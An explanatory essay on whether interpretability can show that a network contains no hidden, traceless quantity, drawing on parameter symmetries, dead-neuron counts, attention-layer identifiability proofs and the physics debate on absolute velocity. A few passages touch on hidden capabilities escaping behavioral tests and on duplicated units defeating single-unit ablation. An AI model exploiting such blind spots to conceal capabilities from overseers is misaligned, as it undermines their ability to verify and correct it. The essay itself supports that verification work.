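# Can interpretability methods rule out internal quantities in learned systems that leave no observable trace?

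## What it means for a quantity inside a network to leave no trace

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable constants. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image or numerical codes for pieces of text, passes them through a series of layers, and returns other numbers, such as a probability for each word that might come next. People design the training procedure that sets the constants, but nobody writes down what the trained network computes between input and output. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish behavioral study, which looks only at pairs of inputs and outputs, from mechanistic study, which examines the computations inside the network.

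Many of the numbers inside a network never show in its outputs, because they cancel out along the way or feed into nothing. Someone may therefore claim that an internal quantity is undetectable, or that a network contains no quantity of some worrying kind. Claims of absence matter for safety because a developer may want to show that a model has no hidden capability. Barez and colleagues note that behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, so judging a claim of absence requires looking inside the network. The claim must first be made precise, because the word "undetectable" leaves most of its meaning unspecified.

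### The parts of a network

A network's weights are the constants it learns in training. Its activations are the numbers it computes with those weights for a particular input, so they change with the input. A forward pass is one run from input to output. The basic component is the unit, or neuron, which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results (often with a constant) and applies a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0.

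A network with two units and one output is enough to show the problem:

h1 = ReLU(2x)

h2 = ReLU(x + 1)

y = 3·h1 + 0·h2

At x = 1, h1 and h2 are both 2, and y is 3·2 + 0·2 = 6. The factor of 6 between x and y is the product of the weight into h1, which is 2, and the weight out of it, which is 3. Weights of 6 and 1 would give the same factor. At x = 1, h1 would then be 6, but y would still be 1·6 = 6. The two versions also give the same y at every other x, including negative x, where both give zero. The network computes h2 on every forward pass but multiplies it by 0, so replacing h2 with 500 would leave y at 6.

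Large language models are mostly transformers, whose layers share one running vector for each position in the text. Each layer adds its output to that vector without overwriting it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that this is why researchers call the sequence of vectors the residual stream. One layer makes two additions. First, attention moves information between positions, giving h′ = h + Attn(h). Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of units much like h1 and h2, works on each position separately, giving h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

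Transformers also normalize vectors, rescaling each to a standard length before the next component uses it. A widely used version divides the vector by its root mean square, √(ε + mean of x²), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring ε, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13), so the next component receives the vector's direction but not its length. This example is less artificial than the 2×3 split, but here too a number inside the model changes while the next component's input stays the same.

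Three tools recur in the research. A probe is a small predictor that a researcher trains to read a property from a network's activations. An ablation replaces a component's activation with something uninformative to see what changes; *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists zero, the average over training data, and a value from another input among the replacements. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, *PatchLens* (2026) copies an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, the activation was sufficient, in that setting, to carry the difference.

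### Record, boundary and access

An internal quantity is any number computed from a network's weights and activations. Examples are the value of h2, the incoming weight of h1, and the length of the residual stream at layer 10. A record is what an observer reads the result from, which may be output probabilities, text, activations, weights, or the state of some other system. A trace is a difference in a specified record that depends on the quantity's value. The system boundary separates the system, for example one forward pass with fixed weights, from its surroundings. Access is what an experimenter may set and read.

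Suppose someone claims that the incoming weight of h1, which is 2 in the 2×3 network, is undetectable. This is true for an observer who can only choose x and read y, because the 2×3 and 6×1 networks give the same y for every x. An observer who reads activations can tell the networks apart, because when x is 1, h1 is 2 in the first and 6 in the second. So can an observer who reads only y but can also set h1, because setting h1 to 1 makes y 3 in the 2×3 network and 1 in the 6×1 network. This observer has the same record as the first but more access. Changing the boundary can also make the weight detectable, since the two networks can diverge if the boundary includes further training. The claim "this weight is undetectable" is therefore neither true nor false until the claimant states the record, boundary and access.

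In real models, whether a quantity leaves a trace also depends on which record is examined. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, studied the trace that a language model's last two steps leave in its output. Normalization puts the final vector on a sphere, and multiplication by the output matrix stretches the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse whose shape is specific to the model. They collected log-probabilities (the logarithms of the output probabilities) from four open models and measured the distance of each output from each model's ellipse. Every output was closest to the ellipse of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. The method even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before it.

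A single generation step suffices for this if the observer has the log-probabilities of every candidate word. Someone who sees only the chosen word cannot test whether the output lies on the ellipse, and the text-based methods that Finlayson and colleagues compare need evidence from many steps. Normalization also leaves a slight trace of the original length. Because of ε, outputs lie very slightly inside the ellipse, by an amount that depends on that length and shrinks in larger models. Ordinary rounding hides this difference, but it would be detectable in outputs recorded with unlimited precision.

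Access needs to be specified with the same care, because the usual labels are ambiguous. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access as access to logs, prompts and records of tool use, but not to the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes limited access to internals, such as neuron activations, in its definition. Only an investigator with the second kind of access could read h1 and determine how the factor 6 splits, but investigators with either kind would report grey-box access. Listing what the investigator could set and read takes more words than a label but avoids this ambiguity.

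### When every number is open to inspection

Unlike with most objects of study, an investigator with full access to a network can read every number in it, by rerunning a forward pass from the stored weights and printing each activation. An internal quantity is by definition a number that one can compute from the weights and activations, so it always leaves a trace in this full record. A claim of "no trace" is therefore meaningful only for a narrower record, such as the output probabilities or the text that users see.

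Full access to a network does not settle every question about it. Printing the activations at x = 1 shows that h2 equals 2, exactly like h1, but does not show that h2 has no effect on the output. To find that out, one has to follow the arithmetic forward to the weight of 0, or intervene on h2. This is quick in a two-unit network, but in a model with billions of weights the path from a unit to the output runs through every later layer, and the unit's effect may depend on the input. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models with open weights have too many possible prompts to enumerate, so measurements of even a fully observed model come from finite samples.

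### Four ways to leave no trace

Claims of tracelessness cover at least four different situations, and evidence that settles one may be worthless for another.

The 2×3 split is a choice of description, like a choice of units, and does not affect what the network computes. Larger networks contain many such choices. For instance, an attention head multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another, and Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that only the product of the two influences the output. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, reconstructed the output matrix of a toy model from its outputs alone, to within rounding error, except for a rotation. Rotating the final hidden vector and adjusting the matrix to compensate leaves every output score unchanged, so no amount of output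 data can recover the rotation.

Choices of description affect activations and can mislead people who compare activations across networks. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) constructed networks that compute exactly the same function, but whose patterns of similarity among activations are almost uncorrelated from one network to another. A researcher who inferred the computation from those patterns would wrongly conclude that the networks do different things.

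The unit h2, by contrast, is inert, meaning that it has no effect on the output over a stated set of inputs with the weights fixed. Some units in working language models come close to this. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) examined two open models and counted a neuron as dead when its share of the training update fell below 1 percent of the average and its typical activation fell below 5 percent of the layer's median. In Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, 5,633 of 524,288 MLP neurons (about 1 percent) met the test on a set of web text. In the first layer of Laguna-XS.2, 2,341 of 8,192 did (about 28 percent). They call the check preliminary, and it identifies neurons with weak activations and small updates but does not measure how removing them would affect the output.

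h2 would be classed as alive because its activation at x = 1 is as large as that of h1, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it is inert. A count of silent neurons misses units of this kind. Dewulf and colleagues also found neurons in later layers of Rnj-1 that had large activations but accounted for a tiny share of the update. h2 would show the same pattern, although the pattern in Rnj-1 could have other explanations.

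Other quantities act only on inputs nobody tried. In the same network, h1 and y are both zero at x = −1, −2 and −3, so a tester who tried only those inputs would conclude that h1 is as inert as h2. Testing x = 1 would reveal the mistake. Such mistakes are much harder to notice in language models because any test set contains only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), a neuron counts as dead if it stays at zero through one training step, which covers a little over a million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). At the recommended setting, more than 30 percent of neurons were dead by this definition, which depends on the tokens in that step as well as the neurons.

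The rarer a feature is, the larger the sample needed to detect it. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero at any moment. Counts of dead features over a single batch were noisy because features with a rare meaning often looked dead, so the paper's main measure uses a window of ten to fifty million tokens. Varied inputs also help. The near-dead neurons of Rnj-1 were almost the same set on web text, code and mathematics, which makes it less likely that they serve some specialty, though they could still matter for an input unlike any of those. In one of Khilar's toy models, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a layer could change without altering any output, because the inputs never used the directions on which those changes acted.

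Finally, a network's behavior may not determine a real fact about how the network works. We can change the running example so that h2 is a copy of h1, also ReLU(2x), and y = 1.5·h1 + 1.5·h2. The new network gives the same y as the original for every x. But if we set h1 to zero at x = 1, the original returns 0 while the new one returns 3. A single unit carries the answer only in the original network, and input-output testing cannot detect this difference.

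He and colleagues built a sharper example from two networks, one whose units feed back into each other and one that is a simple chain. Both have identical input-output statistics at the delay used to read the response, so no number of behavioral trials at that delay can distinguish them. Yet they differ in integrated information, which measures how much causal power a system loses when one cuts the connections between its parts. The looped network has 0.28 bits and the chain has zero. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 between the two networks after about 17 trials. They also report a looser match in trained language models, based on accuracy rather than the whole function. Three models of one family recall the capitals of countries with at least 99.9 percent accuracy, but the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer has two heads in one model and three in each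 of the others.

A choice of description and a feature of the mechanism can fall into the same mathematical category. Theiss and colleagues treat both rescaling a unit and duplicating it as weight changes that preserve the network's function. Whether the duplicate matters depends on the question. Replacing a unit with two half-strength copies doesn't change what the network outputs, but it can defeat a plan to switch off a dangerous behavior by removing one unit.

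### What to write down first

Anyone judging such a claim should therefore specify the quantity, the record, the boundary, the access and the set of inputs before looking at any evidence. The quantity should be given as a formula or a procedure, because a phrase like "the model's hidden goal" doesn't define something anyone can compute. A claim that no such quantity exists also needs to state the class of candidates it covers, such as all single units or all directions in the residual stream.

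The claim also needs a tolerance. A silent ReLU unit outputs exactly zero, but many current models use smoother activation functions. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and suggests that their smoother function, SiLU, may be the reason. In such models, "no effect" usually means an effect below a chosen cutoff. Bushnaq and colleagues faced the same choice in defining when two settings of the weights implement the same function. Their measure averages the squared difference between the two networks' outputs over a stated dataset. A value of zero means the outputs are identical on every input in that dataset, though they may differ on other inputs. They leave open how large a nonzero value to ignore and suggest choosing the threshold to suit the question.

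It helps to fix the record and the inputs in advance, because someone who claims that a quantity leaves no trace, and then finds one, can otherwise narrow the record or drop an input until the trace disappears. He et al. registered their claims about language models, with thresholds and candidate components, before the first live query.

In one forward pass with fixed weights, an observer who can set x to any real number and h2 to any value, and who reads y exactly, will find that y does not depend on h2. One line of arithmetic shows this. People would tend to shorten the claim to "h2 is undetectable", which is wrong because anyone who prints the activations at x = 1 will see that h2 is 2.

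## Does having no effect make a quantity undetectable?

The best-developed argument that a quantity with no effect is undetectable comes from physics. Newton held that space exists independently of the bodies in it, so every body has an absolute velocity, meaning its velocity through space itself. He also held that nobody can detect this velocity. Manero, Muciño and Okon (2026), in *On the detection of absolute velocity in a Newtonian universe*, point out that modern presentations drop absolute space and treat all velocities as relative, so the dispute over whether absolute velocity is detectable concerns an imaginary universe that works as Newton described. The case is useful because the parties disagree even though they all accept that absolute velocity is real in that universe and that, with ordinary forces, it makes no difference to how bodies move relative to one another.

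### The argument from symmetry

A boost adds the same constant velocity to every body. In Newton's theory of gravity, the Earth's acceleration toward the Sun depends on the difference between their positions, r1 − r2. *Symmetries and Measurements* (Murgueitio Ramírez 2024), a survey of the debate, explains how a boost affects this law. A boost of velocity v adds vt to each position after time t, and these additions cancel in r1 − r2. The accelerations also stay the same, because v is constant. The boosted Earth and Sun therefore obey the same law as before. Adding the same acceleration to every body would add a term to the equation. Physicists call a change that preserves the laws a symmetry, so in the standard formulation boosts are symmetries of Newtonian gravity and uniform accelerations are not.

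It follows that distances and relative velocities develop in the same way with or without the boost. Galileo's example was a ship in uniform motion, where everything in the cabin below decks happens just as it would in harbor. Any instrument that supposedly displays absolute velocity does so through a needle's position relative to a dial, or a pattern of lit segments on a screen, and a boost changes neither. The instrument therefore gives the same reading before and after the boost, although its absolute velocity has changed. On this argument, no reading can reveal absolute velocity.

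This assumes that forces depend only on relative quantities. Manero and colleagues describe a gravity-like force whose strength depends on the absolute speed of the two bodies' center of mass. The force acts equally and oppositely on both bodies, and its law is the same in all places and directions, but it would give absolute velocity visible effects. Manero and colleagues then argue that the conclusion doesn't follow even if forces do depend only on relative quantities.

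### What the instrument stores its result in

Roberts (2008), in *A Puzzle about Laws, Symmetries and Measurability*, states the argument most carefully. Suppose a working absolute speedometer moves at speed 5 and its needle points to 5. A boost of 10 in the direction of travel raises its speed to 15, but the needle still points to 5. If the laws of nature guaranteed that the instrument was reliable, the needle would have to point to both 5 and 15, which is a contradiction.

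Roberts points out that the contradiction depends on assuming that a boost cannot break the speedometer and, more importantly, that the speedometer stores its result in something a boost does not change, such as the angle between a needle and a dial. If the speedometer instead stored its result in the absolute speed of a small block, a boost would change the stored result along with the speed being measured, and there would be no contradiction.

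According to what Roberts calls the Measurability-Invariance Principle, every measurable quantity stays the same under all symmetries of the laws. He finds the same pattern in electrodynamics, special relativity and quantum mechanics, and asks why it holds. The laws of mechanics alone cannot explain it, since they relate masses, forces and distances and contain no concept of measurement. The principle follows only from the laws together with a separate account of what people can measure.

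Roberts finds it circular to deny that absolute velocity is well defined on the grounds that the space-time best suited to Newton's laws does not include it. Physicists prefer that space-time because it avoids surplus structure, but absolute velocity counts as surplus only if nobody can measure it, and whether anyone can is the point at issue.

The symmetry implies that absolute velocity leaves no trace in any record that consists of relative quantities. To conclude that absolute velocity is undetectable, we must also assume that observers have no other records.

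### Why the record might have to be relative

Roberts defends the missing premise with a story about communication. Sally belongs to a species that can sense its own absolute speed. She senses hers accurately and reports it to Harry in a letter. A boost that added the same velocity to everything in their world would change Sally's speed but leave the ink in the same pattern on the paper, so the letter would be false. Other boosts would also make the letter false, so Sally's report is true in only a vanishingly small share of the worlds in which she writes it.

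If her sense organ fails in the boosted worlds, it fails whenever the speed changes, so it is not a reliable organ for speed. If she lies, or cannot write what she means, then her species has no dependable way to report such measurements by letter. Reinterpreting the words so that the letter comes out true doesn't help either. Roberts adds a second pair of correspondents, whom the boost affects differently, and a reinterpretation that makes one letter true makes the other false.

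Sally could still send Harry a message in a medium that boosts do affect, such as blocks moving at chosen absolute speeds. Roberts allows for this, but argues that her species would then have ordinary media, like letters, that work for some measurements and are useless in principle for others. We humans, by contrast, can communicate whatever we measure, can in principle use any public medium for any message, and have some media that consist entirely of boost-invariant quantities. From these premises Roberts concludes that we cannot perceive anything that a boost would change. He admits that the premises are facts about humans that could have been otherwise.

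Manero and colleagues object that facts about human communication can't show what is detectable in a universe that isn't ours. This is a fair objection to the claim that Newton's theory alone makes absolute velocity undetectable, but it is much less damaging if the question is whether observers who share results as we do could detect it. Roberts presents his argument as an answer to something close to that second question. According to Manero and colleagues, Dasgupta's *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)* (2016) accepts that one body's absolute velocity can become correlated with another's, yet still endorses Roberts's argument.

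Wallace tries to derive the result from the dynamics, without relying on the anthropology, in *Observability, Redundancy, and Modality for Dynamical Symmetry Transformations* (2022), a chapter in a volume edited by Read and Teh. As Manero and colleagues explain his method, he writes every state of a system as a pair (O, g), where O contains everything the symmetry leaves unchanged and g contains what it changes. Applying a symmetry h turns (O, g) into (O, hg).

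Two bodies moving along a line at velocities 0 and 4 show how this works. Let O be the difference between their velocities and g the velocity of the first body, so the state (O, g) is (4, 0). A boost of 10 raises the velocities to 10 and 14, which changes the state to (4, 10). If the forces depend only on relative quantities, the later value of O depends on its present value and not on g. If an instrument inside the system stores its reading in O, the reading cannot depend on g.

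Wallace's main contribution to the question is to extend this argument to a separate measuring device. If the device shares the symmetry, the object and the device together form a larger system with the same symmetry, and the argument applies again. Gomes (2021), in *The role of representational conventions in assessing the empirical significance of symmetries*, quotes an earlier paper in which Wallace notes that physicists usually treat an observation as an intervention from outside the system they are modeling. A symmetry of the system then affects what is observable when it extends to those interventions too. Wallace's general answer to whether quantities that vary under a symmetry are unobservable is therefore "it depends".

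Manero and colleagues accept the mathematics but not the requirement that a reading be independent of g. Wallace notes that a system can encode one variant quantity in another. Manero and colleagues argue that he rules out such records by stipulation, so his conclusion depends on the same premise that Roberts had to defend separately.

### A collision that records absolute velocity

Their main example is an elastic collision on a line, in which a measuring device strikes an object whose velocity it is supposed to record. Let the device have mass 1 and the object mass 3. Conservation of momentum and energy gives

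device's final velocity = −0.5 × device's initial velocity + 1.5 × object's initial velocity

If the device starts at velocity 0 and the object at velocity 4, the device ends at velocity 6. A boost of 10 changes the starting velocities to 10 and 14, and the device ends at −5 + 21 = 16, so its final velocity also rises by 10.

| Case | Device before | Object before | Device after | Change in device |
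|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Faster object | 0 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Original, boosted by 10 | 10 | 14 | 16 | 6 |

As long as the device always starts at 0, its final velocity is 1.5 times the object's initial velocity, so the initial velocity can be calculated exactly from the final one. The forces in the collision depend only on relative quantities, but the device's absolute velocity now carries a trace of the object's. Manero and colleagues conclude that the standard argument is circular. The symmetry shows that relative quantities carry no information about absolute velocity, but to conclude that absolute velocity is undetectable, one must also assume that only relative quantities can be records.

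The obvious reply is that the experimenter must already know the device's starting velocity, and Manero and colleagues do say that it has to be "known" and "fixed". Suppose an experimenter in the boosted world somehow learns that the device ended at 16, but wrongly believes that it started at 0. She will calculate that the object's initial velocity was 16/1.5, or about 10.7, when it was actually 14. To get 14, she needs to know that the device started at 10, which is itself an absolute velocity. She would also need some way to learn the final value of 16. She can, however, easily observe that the device's velocity changed by 6, the same change as in the original world. From this she can work out that the object was initially moving 4 faster than the device, which is a relative velocity.

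An ordinary measurement also requires a device in a known starting state, but an experimenter can check that the device is at rest relative to her bench, because that is a relative fact. To check that it is at absolute rest, she would need a second device that records absolute velocity, and she would have to check that device's starting state too. The collision therefore lets her learn one absolute velocity only if she already knows another.

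This reply weakens the collision as an example of detection, but it doesn't repair the original argument. Manero and colleagues claim only that Newton's laws alone don't show absolute velocity to be undetectable, and they say explicitly that they haven't shown it to be detectable. Their claim seems right, because the reply itself relies on a view about which facts an experimenter can check by looking, and Newton's laws don't include one.

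They make the same point with an invented world whose particles have two kinds of property, A and B. Each kind affects only properties of its own kind. If someone rules that every measurement must be recorded in an A-property, all B-properties become undetectable. An equally arbitrary rule in favor of B would make all A-properties undetectable. Both kinds are equally real, and a system of particles that has both could record both. The separation only prevents anyone from recording a B-property in an A-property.

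In his doctoral thesis, *Topics on Foundations of Physics*, Muciño Gómez (2026) generalizes this, suggesting that whatever a physical theory posits is, according to that theory, detectable at least in principle unless someone adds a special postulate to exclude it. This claim goes further than the examples support. In the A and B world, an observer whose senses and memory consist entirely of A-properties will never learn anything about B, and no special postulate is needed to explain why. Even if some possible system could record a quantity, that is little help to an observer who is not such a system and cannot use one.

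### The car on the motionless road

Another criticism concerns the meaning of "measure". Middleton and Murgueitio Ramírez (2021), in *Measuring Absolute Velocity*, imagine a Newtonian world containing a long straight road at absolute rest and a car with an ordinary speedometer. The speedometer responds to the car's motion relative to the road. Since the road is at absolute rest, the number on the dial is also the car's absolute speed.

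Roberts would deny that the speedometer measures absolute speed, because it would show the wrong number if the whole world were moving. Middleton and Murgueitio Ramírez think he demands too much by requiring an instrument to be right in every situation that the laws of nature allow, given suitable operating conditions. Those laws also allow a freak fluctuation of the mercury in a working thermometer, yet nobody concludes that thermometers don't measure temperature. The two propose a weaker test: the reading must be correct, and if the quantity had been different, the reading would have been different to match. They argue that the speedometer measures absolute speed by this test, because if the car had been going faster, the road would still have been at rest and the speedometer would have shown the higher speed.

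Jacobs (2020), in *Absolute Velocities Are Unmeasurable*, rejects both the test and the result. He adds the condition that the reading must also stay correct in similar situations where the quantity keeps its actual value. If the road drifted slightly while the car kept its absolute speed, the dial would be wrong. He also disputes which alternative is closest to the actual situation. A world in which everything moves faster together looks exactly like the original, so he considers it closer than one in which only the car speeds up. If everything did move faster together, the speedometer would fail even the test without his added condition. Middleton and Murgueitio Ramírez replied in *Response to Jacobs* (2022) that both criticisms fail. On closeness, they had argued from ordinary practice that when we ask what a thermometer would have shown if a patient had been one degree warmer, we don't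 imagine the whole universe one degree warmer.

The two sides agree about everything the speedometer does, so looking at it can't settle their disagreement. Luc (2023), in *The Unmeasurability of Absolute Velocities*, suggests that they have overlooked the person using it. In her view, measurement requires both a dependable relation between the reading and the quantity and a user who has reasons, ultimately based on observation, to believe that the relation holds. The driver has no such reasons, because everything she observes would be the same if the road were moving.

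Murgueitio Ramírez replies that scientists in that world might have good reasons to think the road is at rest, just as intelligent people once had reasons to think the Earth was. This reply seems weak, because scientists in a boosted copy of the world would have exactly the same reasons and would be wrong. It may show that the belief could be reasonable, but the speedometer would do nothing to make it so. Luc's requirement also explains the problem with the collision, where the experimenter had no reason to believe that the device started at 0.

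### Systems that are not closed

Murgueitio Ramírez separates two easily confused claims. The first is that nobody can detect a system's absolute motion from inside it, for example in a windowless spaceship far from anything else. This is true on every account of measurement he surveys, although those accounts assume an observable pointer, and Manero and colleagues would object to that assumption. The second, much stronger claim is that nobody can detect absolute motion at all. Physicists mostly discuss the first claim, while philosophers have argued about the second for about fifteen years.

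The spaceship is no longer closed if it has a radar pointed at an outside object. The same applies to Galileo's ship. Gomes describes how boosting the ship alone changes its velocity relative to the shore but changes nothing in the cabin, so someone on the shore can detect the boost while passengers below deck cannot. The person on the shore is still measuring a relative velocity, and a boost that included the shore and everyone on it would again go unnoticed.

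Murgueitio Ramírez notes that electric potential works in much the same way. A voltmeter measures the difference in potential between an object and something else, such as the ground. Its reading changes by 100 volts if only the object's potential rises by that amount, but stays the same if the potential of everything rises equally.

A lack of effect inside the boundary therefore supports a claim of undetectability only if everything outside that could couple to the quantity shares the symmetry, meaning that the change extends to it without altering any of its records. An outside observer may meet this condition in two ways. If her records stay the same when only the system changes, the quantity is undetectable for her. If they stay the same only when she changes along with the system, as the shore must move with the ship, then the joint change is hidden from her, but she can still detect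 a change in the system alone.

### A network and its investigator

These authors write about physics, so applying their arguments to neural networks is an inference that they do not make themselves. Changing the 2×3 network to the 6×1 version is the counterpart of a boost. The change triples the incoming weight of h1 and leaves y the same. If an observer can only choose x and read y, her records are the same for both versions, so she cannot detect the change.

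An investigator who can set or read h1 can tell the two versions apart. The symmetry doesn't extend to her, because the numbers she types in for h1 and the units in which her screen displays it don't triple along with h1.

The analogy with absolute velocity fails here because the investigator is outside the system she studies. A boost of the universe also moves the physicist and her instruments, whereas rescaling a network's weights changes neither the investigator nor hers. With access to activations, she is like the person on the shore. Applying the physics argument without its condition on observers therefore leads to the wrong conclusion that the weight is undetectable to her.

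The example of Sally's letter applies more directly. Suppose a user asks a language model to state the incoming weight of a unit whose weights can be rescaled in this way. An exact rescaling leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged for every prompt, including this question. Each answer is therefore as likely after the rescaling as before, but it can be correct for at most one of the two versions. Training the model to report on itself would not solve the problem, because the weights could be rescaled again afterward. Without independent information about the scale, the model's answer is no evidence about the weight.

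Independent information can help determine a quantity when the output alone is not enough, as the known starting velocity did in the collision. If the developer publishes that the incoming weight is 2, a user who sees y = 6 at x = 1 can work out that the outgoing weight is 3. From the output alone, she could have worked out only the product of the two weights.

The inert unit h2 resembles a B-property in a world where only A may be recorded. Changing h2 does not change y, and no change in the observer is needed for this to hold. h2 is therefore undetectable in the stronger sense to someone who reads only y. But a program that logs activations reads h2 directly and will record the change.

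So anyone who argues that h2 is undetectable because it has no effect on y needs to list everything else that could read or respond to h2, and explain why the resulting record would stay the same in each case. For a single forward pass that nobody monitors, the list may be empty. For a model in use, it could include monitoring software, further training, and conversion to another number format. If the list is incomplete, they can conclude only that h2 leaves no trace in y, which is provable from the network's equations alone.

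## Proving from the equations that a quantity never changes the output

Testing can cover only finitely many inputs, but algebra can cover all of them because it treats the input as a symbol. The method is to write the network's output as a formula, change some of the weights, and show that the change cancels. If it cancels for every input, the change is a parameter symmetry, and outputs alone cannot determine any quantity that it alters.

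The proof must cover every input and concern the output itself, because some symmetries preserve less. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey, also lists symmetries that preserve the output only on a particular batch of data, and others that preserve the training loss (the number that training reduces) but not the output. For example, some training methods compare pairs of inputs and compute the loss only from the inner product of the two output vectors. Rotating all output vectors together leaves every inner product the same, so the change can be detected from the outputs but not from the loss.

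### Units and output scores

The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum over its units:

y = a1·ReLU(w1·x + b1) + a2·ReLU(w2·x + b2) + …

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so we can reorder the units freely, provided each one keeps its own weights. A unit's position in the list therefore has no effect on y.

Rescaling takes one more step. Multiply a unit's incoming weight and its constant by a positive number c, and divide its outgoing weight by c:

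(a/c)·ReLU(c·w·x + c·b) = (a/c)·c·ReLU(w·x + b) = a·ReLU(w·x + b)

With c = 3, this turns the 2×3 network into the 6×1 network. The middle step relies on ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z), which fails for negative c. If c is −1 and z is 3, the left side is 0 and the right side is −3. The step also fails for many other activation functions. Raising the input of SiLU from 1 to 2 more than doubles its output, from 0.73 to 1.76. In a plain SiLU unit, the outgoing weight therefore can't compensate for a change in the incoming one. Tanh, an S-shaped function common in older networks, allows only a change of sign. A claim that a unit's scale is invisible therefore needs a separate derivation for each activation function.

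A language model's final matrix produces one score, or logit, for each word that might come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Adding the same number c to every logit gives

e^(zi + c) / Σ e^(zj + c) = e^c·e^zi / (e^c·Σ e^zj) = e^zi / Σ e^zj

so logits of 1 and 3 give the same probabilities as logits of 101 and 103, namely 0.12 and 0.88. The number c may even differ from one input to the next. Adding the same vector g to every row of the final matrix adds g·x to every logit, where x is the final hidden vector, and this cancels too. The average logit is therefore invisible to an observer who reads probabilities, though not to one who reads the logits themselves.

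### Changing coordinates inside attention

An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, and an output matrix converts this average to the width of the residual stream.

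Take a query q = (1, 2) and a key k = (3, 1). Their score is 1·3 + 2·1 = 5. Now double the first coordinate of the query and halve the second, and do the reverse to the key. This gives q′ = (2, 1) and k′ = (1.5, 2), with a score of 2·1.5 + 1·2 = 5. One match proves little, since (5, 0) and (1, 0) also give 5. But the same recipe works for every query and key:

(2·q1)·(k1/2) + (q2/2)·(2·k2) = q1·k1 + q2·k2

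Any invertible matrix M can take the place of the doubling and halving, as long as the keys undergo the inverse of its transpose. To see this in the weights, let X be the input with one row per position, and let W_Q and W_K be the query and key matrices. Apart from a constant divisor, the table of all scores is

(X·W_Q)·(X·W_K)ᵀ = X·(W_Q·W_Kᵀ)·Xᵀ

so the two matrices affect the scores only through their product. The same is true of the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O. Inserting an invertible matrix N and its inverse between them gives W_V·N·N⁻¹·W_O, which is again W_V·W_O.

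In *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024), van Nierop counted the weight directions this leaves free in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found 1,473,409, or about 1.3 percent of the number of parameters. Of these, 1,179,648 come from the M and N matrices, since GPT-2 has 144 heads and each head has one M and one N with 64 × 64 entries each. The other 293,761 come from rotating the whole residual stream. GPT-2's normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their spread. Neither step interferes with a rotation that leaves the mean unchanged, so the matrices that read from the stream can undo the rotation. The rotation has to be the same in every layer because each layer adds its output to the stream.

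### What the output of attention does fix

These calculations show that certain changes are invisible. They don't show that all other changes are visible, and anyone who claims that the outputs determine W_Q·W_Kᵀ needs that converse. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved it for an attention layer with several heads. Their theorem compares two settings of the weights with the same number of heads, under these assumptions:

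- The query, key and value vectors of each head are no longer than the vectors in the residual stream.
- In every head, W_Q·W_Kᵀ and W_V·W_O have full rank, which here means the highest rank that the head's dimensions allow.
- Within each setting, no two heads have the same W_Q·W_Kᵀ.

The two settings then give the same output for every input of every length if and only if they differ by a reordering of the heads, an invertible M for each head's queries and keys, and an invertible N for each head's values and output matrix. These changes therefore form the layer's largest symmetry group.

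The reason lies in the formula for the whole layer. If A stands for W_Q·W_Kᵀ (with the constant divisor) and B for W_V·W_O, the output is the sum over heads of

softmax(X·A·Xᵀ)·X·B

Tran and colleagues first prove that if a sum of heads with different A is zero for every X of every length, then every B in it is zero, so such heads cannot cancel one another. If two settings compute the same function, the difference between their outputs is zero for every input, and that difference is again a sum of this form. A head whose A occurs in only one setting would need B = 0, which the rank assumption excludes. So every head has a partner in the other setting with the same A, and their Bs must also be equal. Two ways of factoring a matrix into full-rank factors of the same size differ only by an invertible matrix and its inverse, so the function determines the products but not the individual factors.

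Without the assumptions, there would be more symmetries. Two heads with the same A would use the same attention weights, so moving part of B from one head to the other would not change the sum. If W_V·W_O had less than full rank, a head could have a value coordinate that the output matrix multiplies by zero. This coordinate would be the counterpart of h2, and the weights leading into it could take any value. Tran and colleagues note that randomly initialized weights generically meet the assumptions. Training could in principle produce weights that don't, but anyone with access to the weights can check by computing the ranks and comparing the products.

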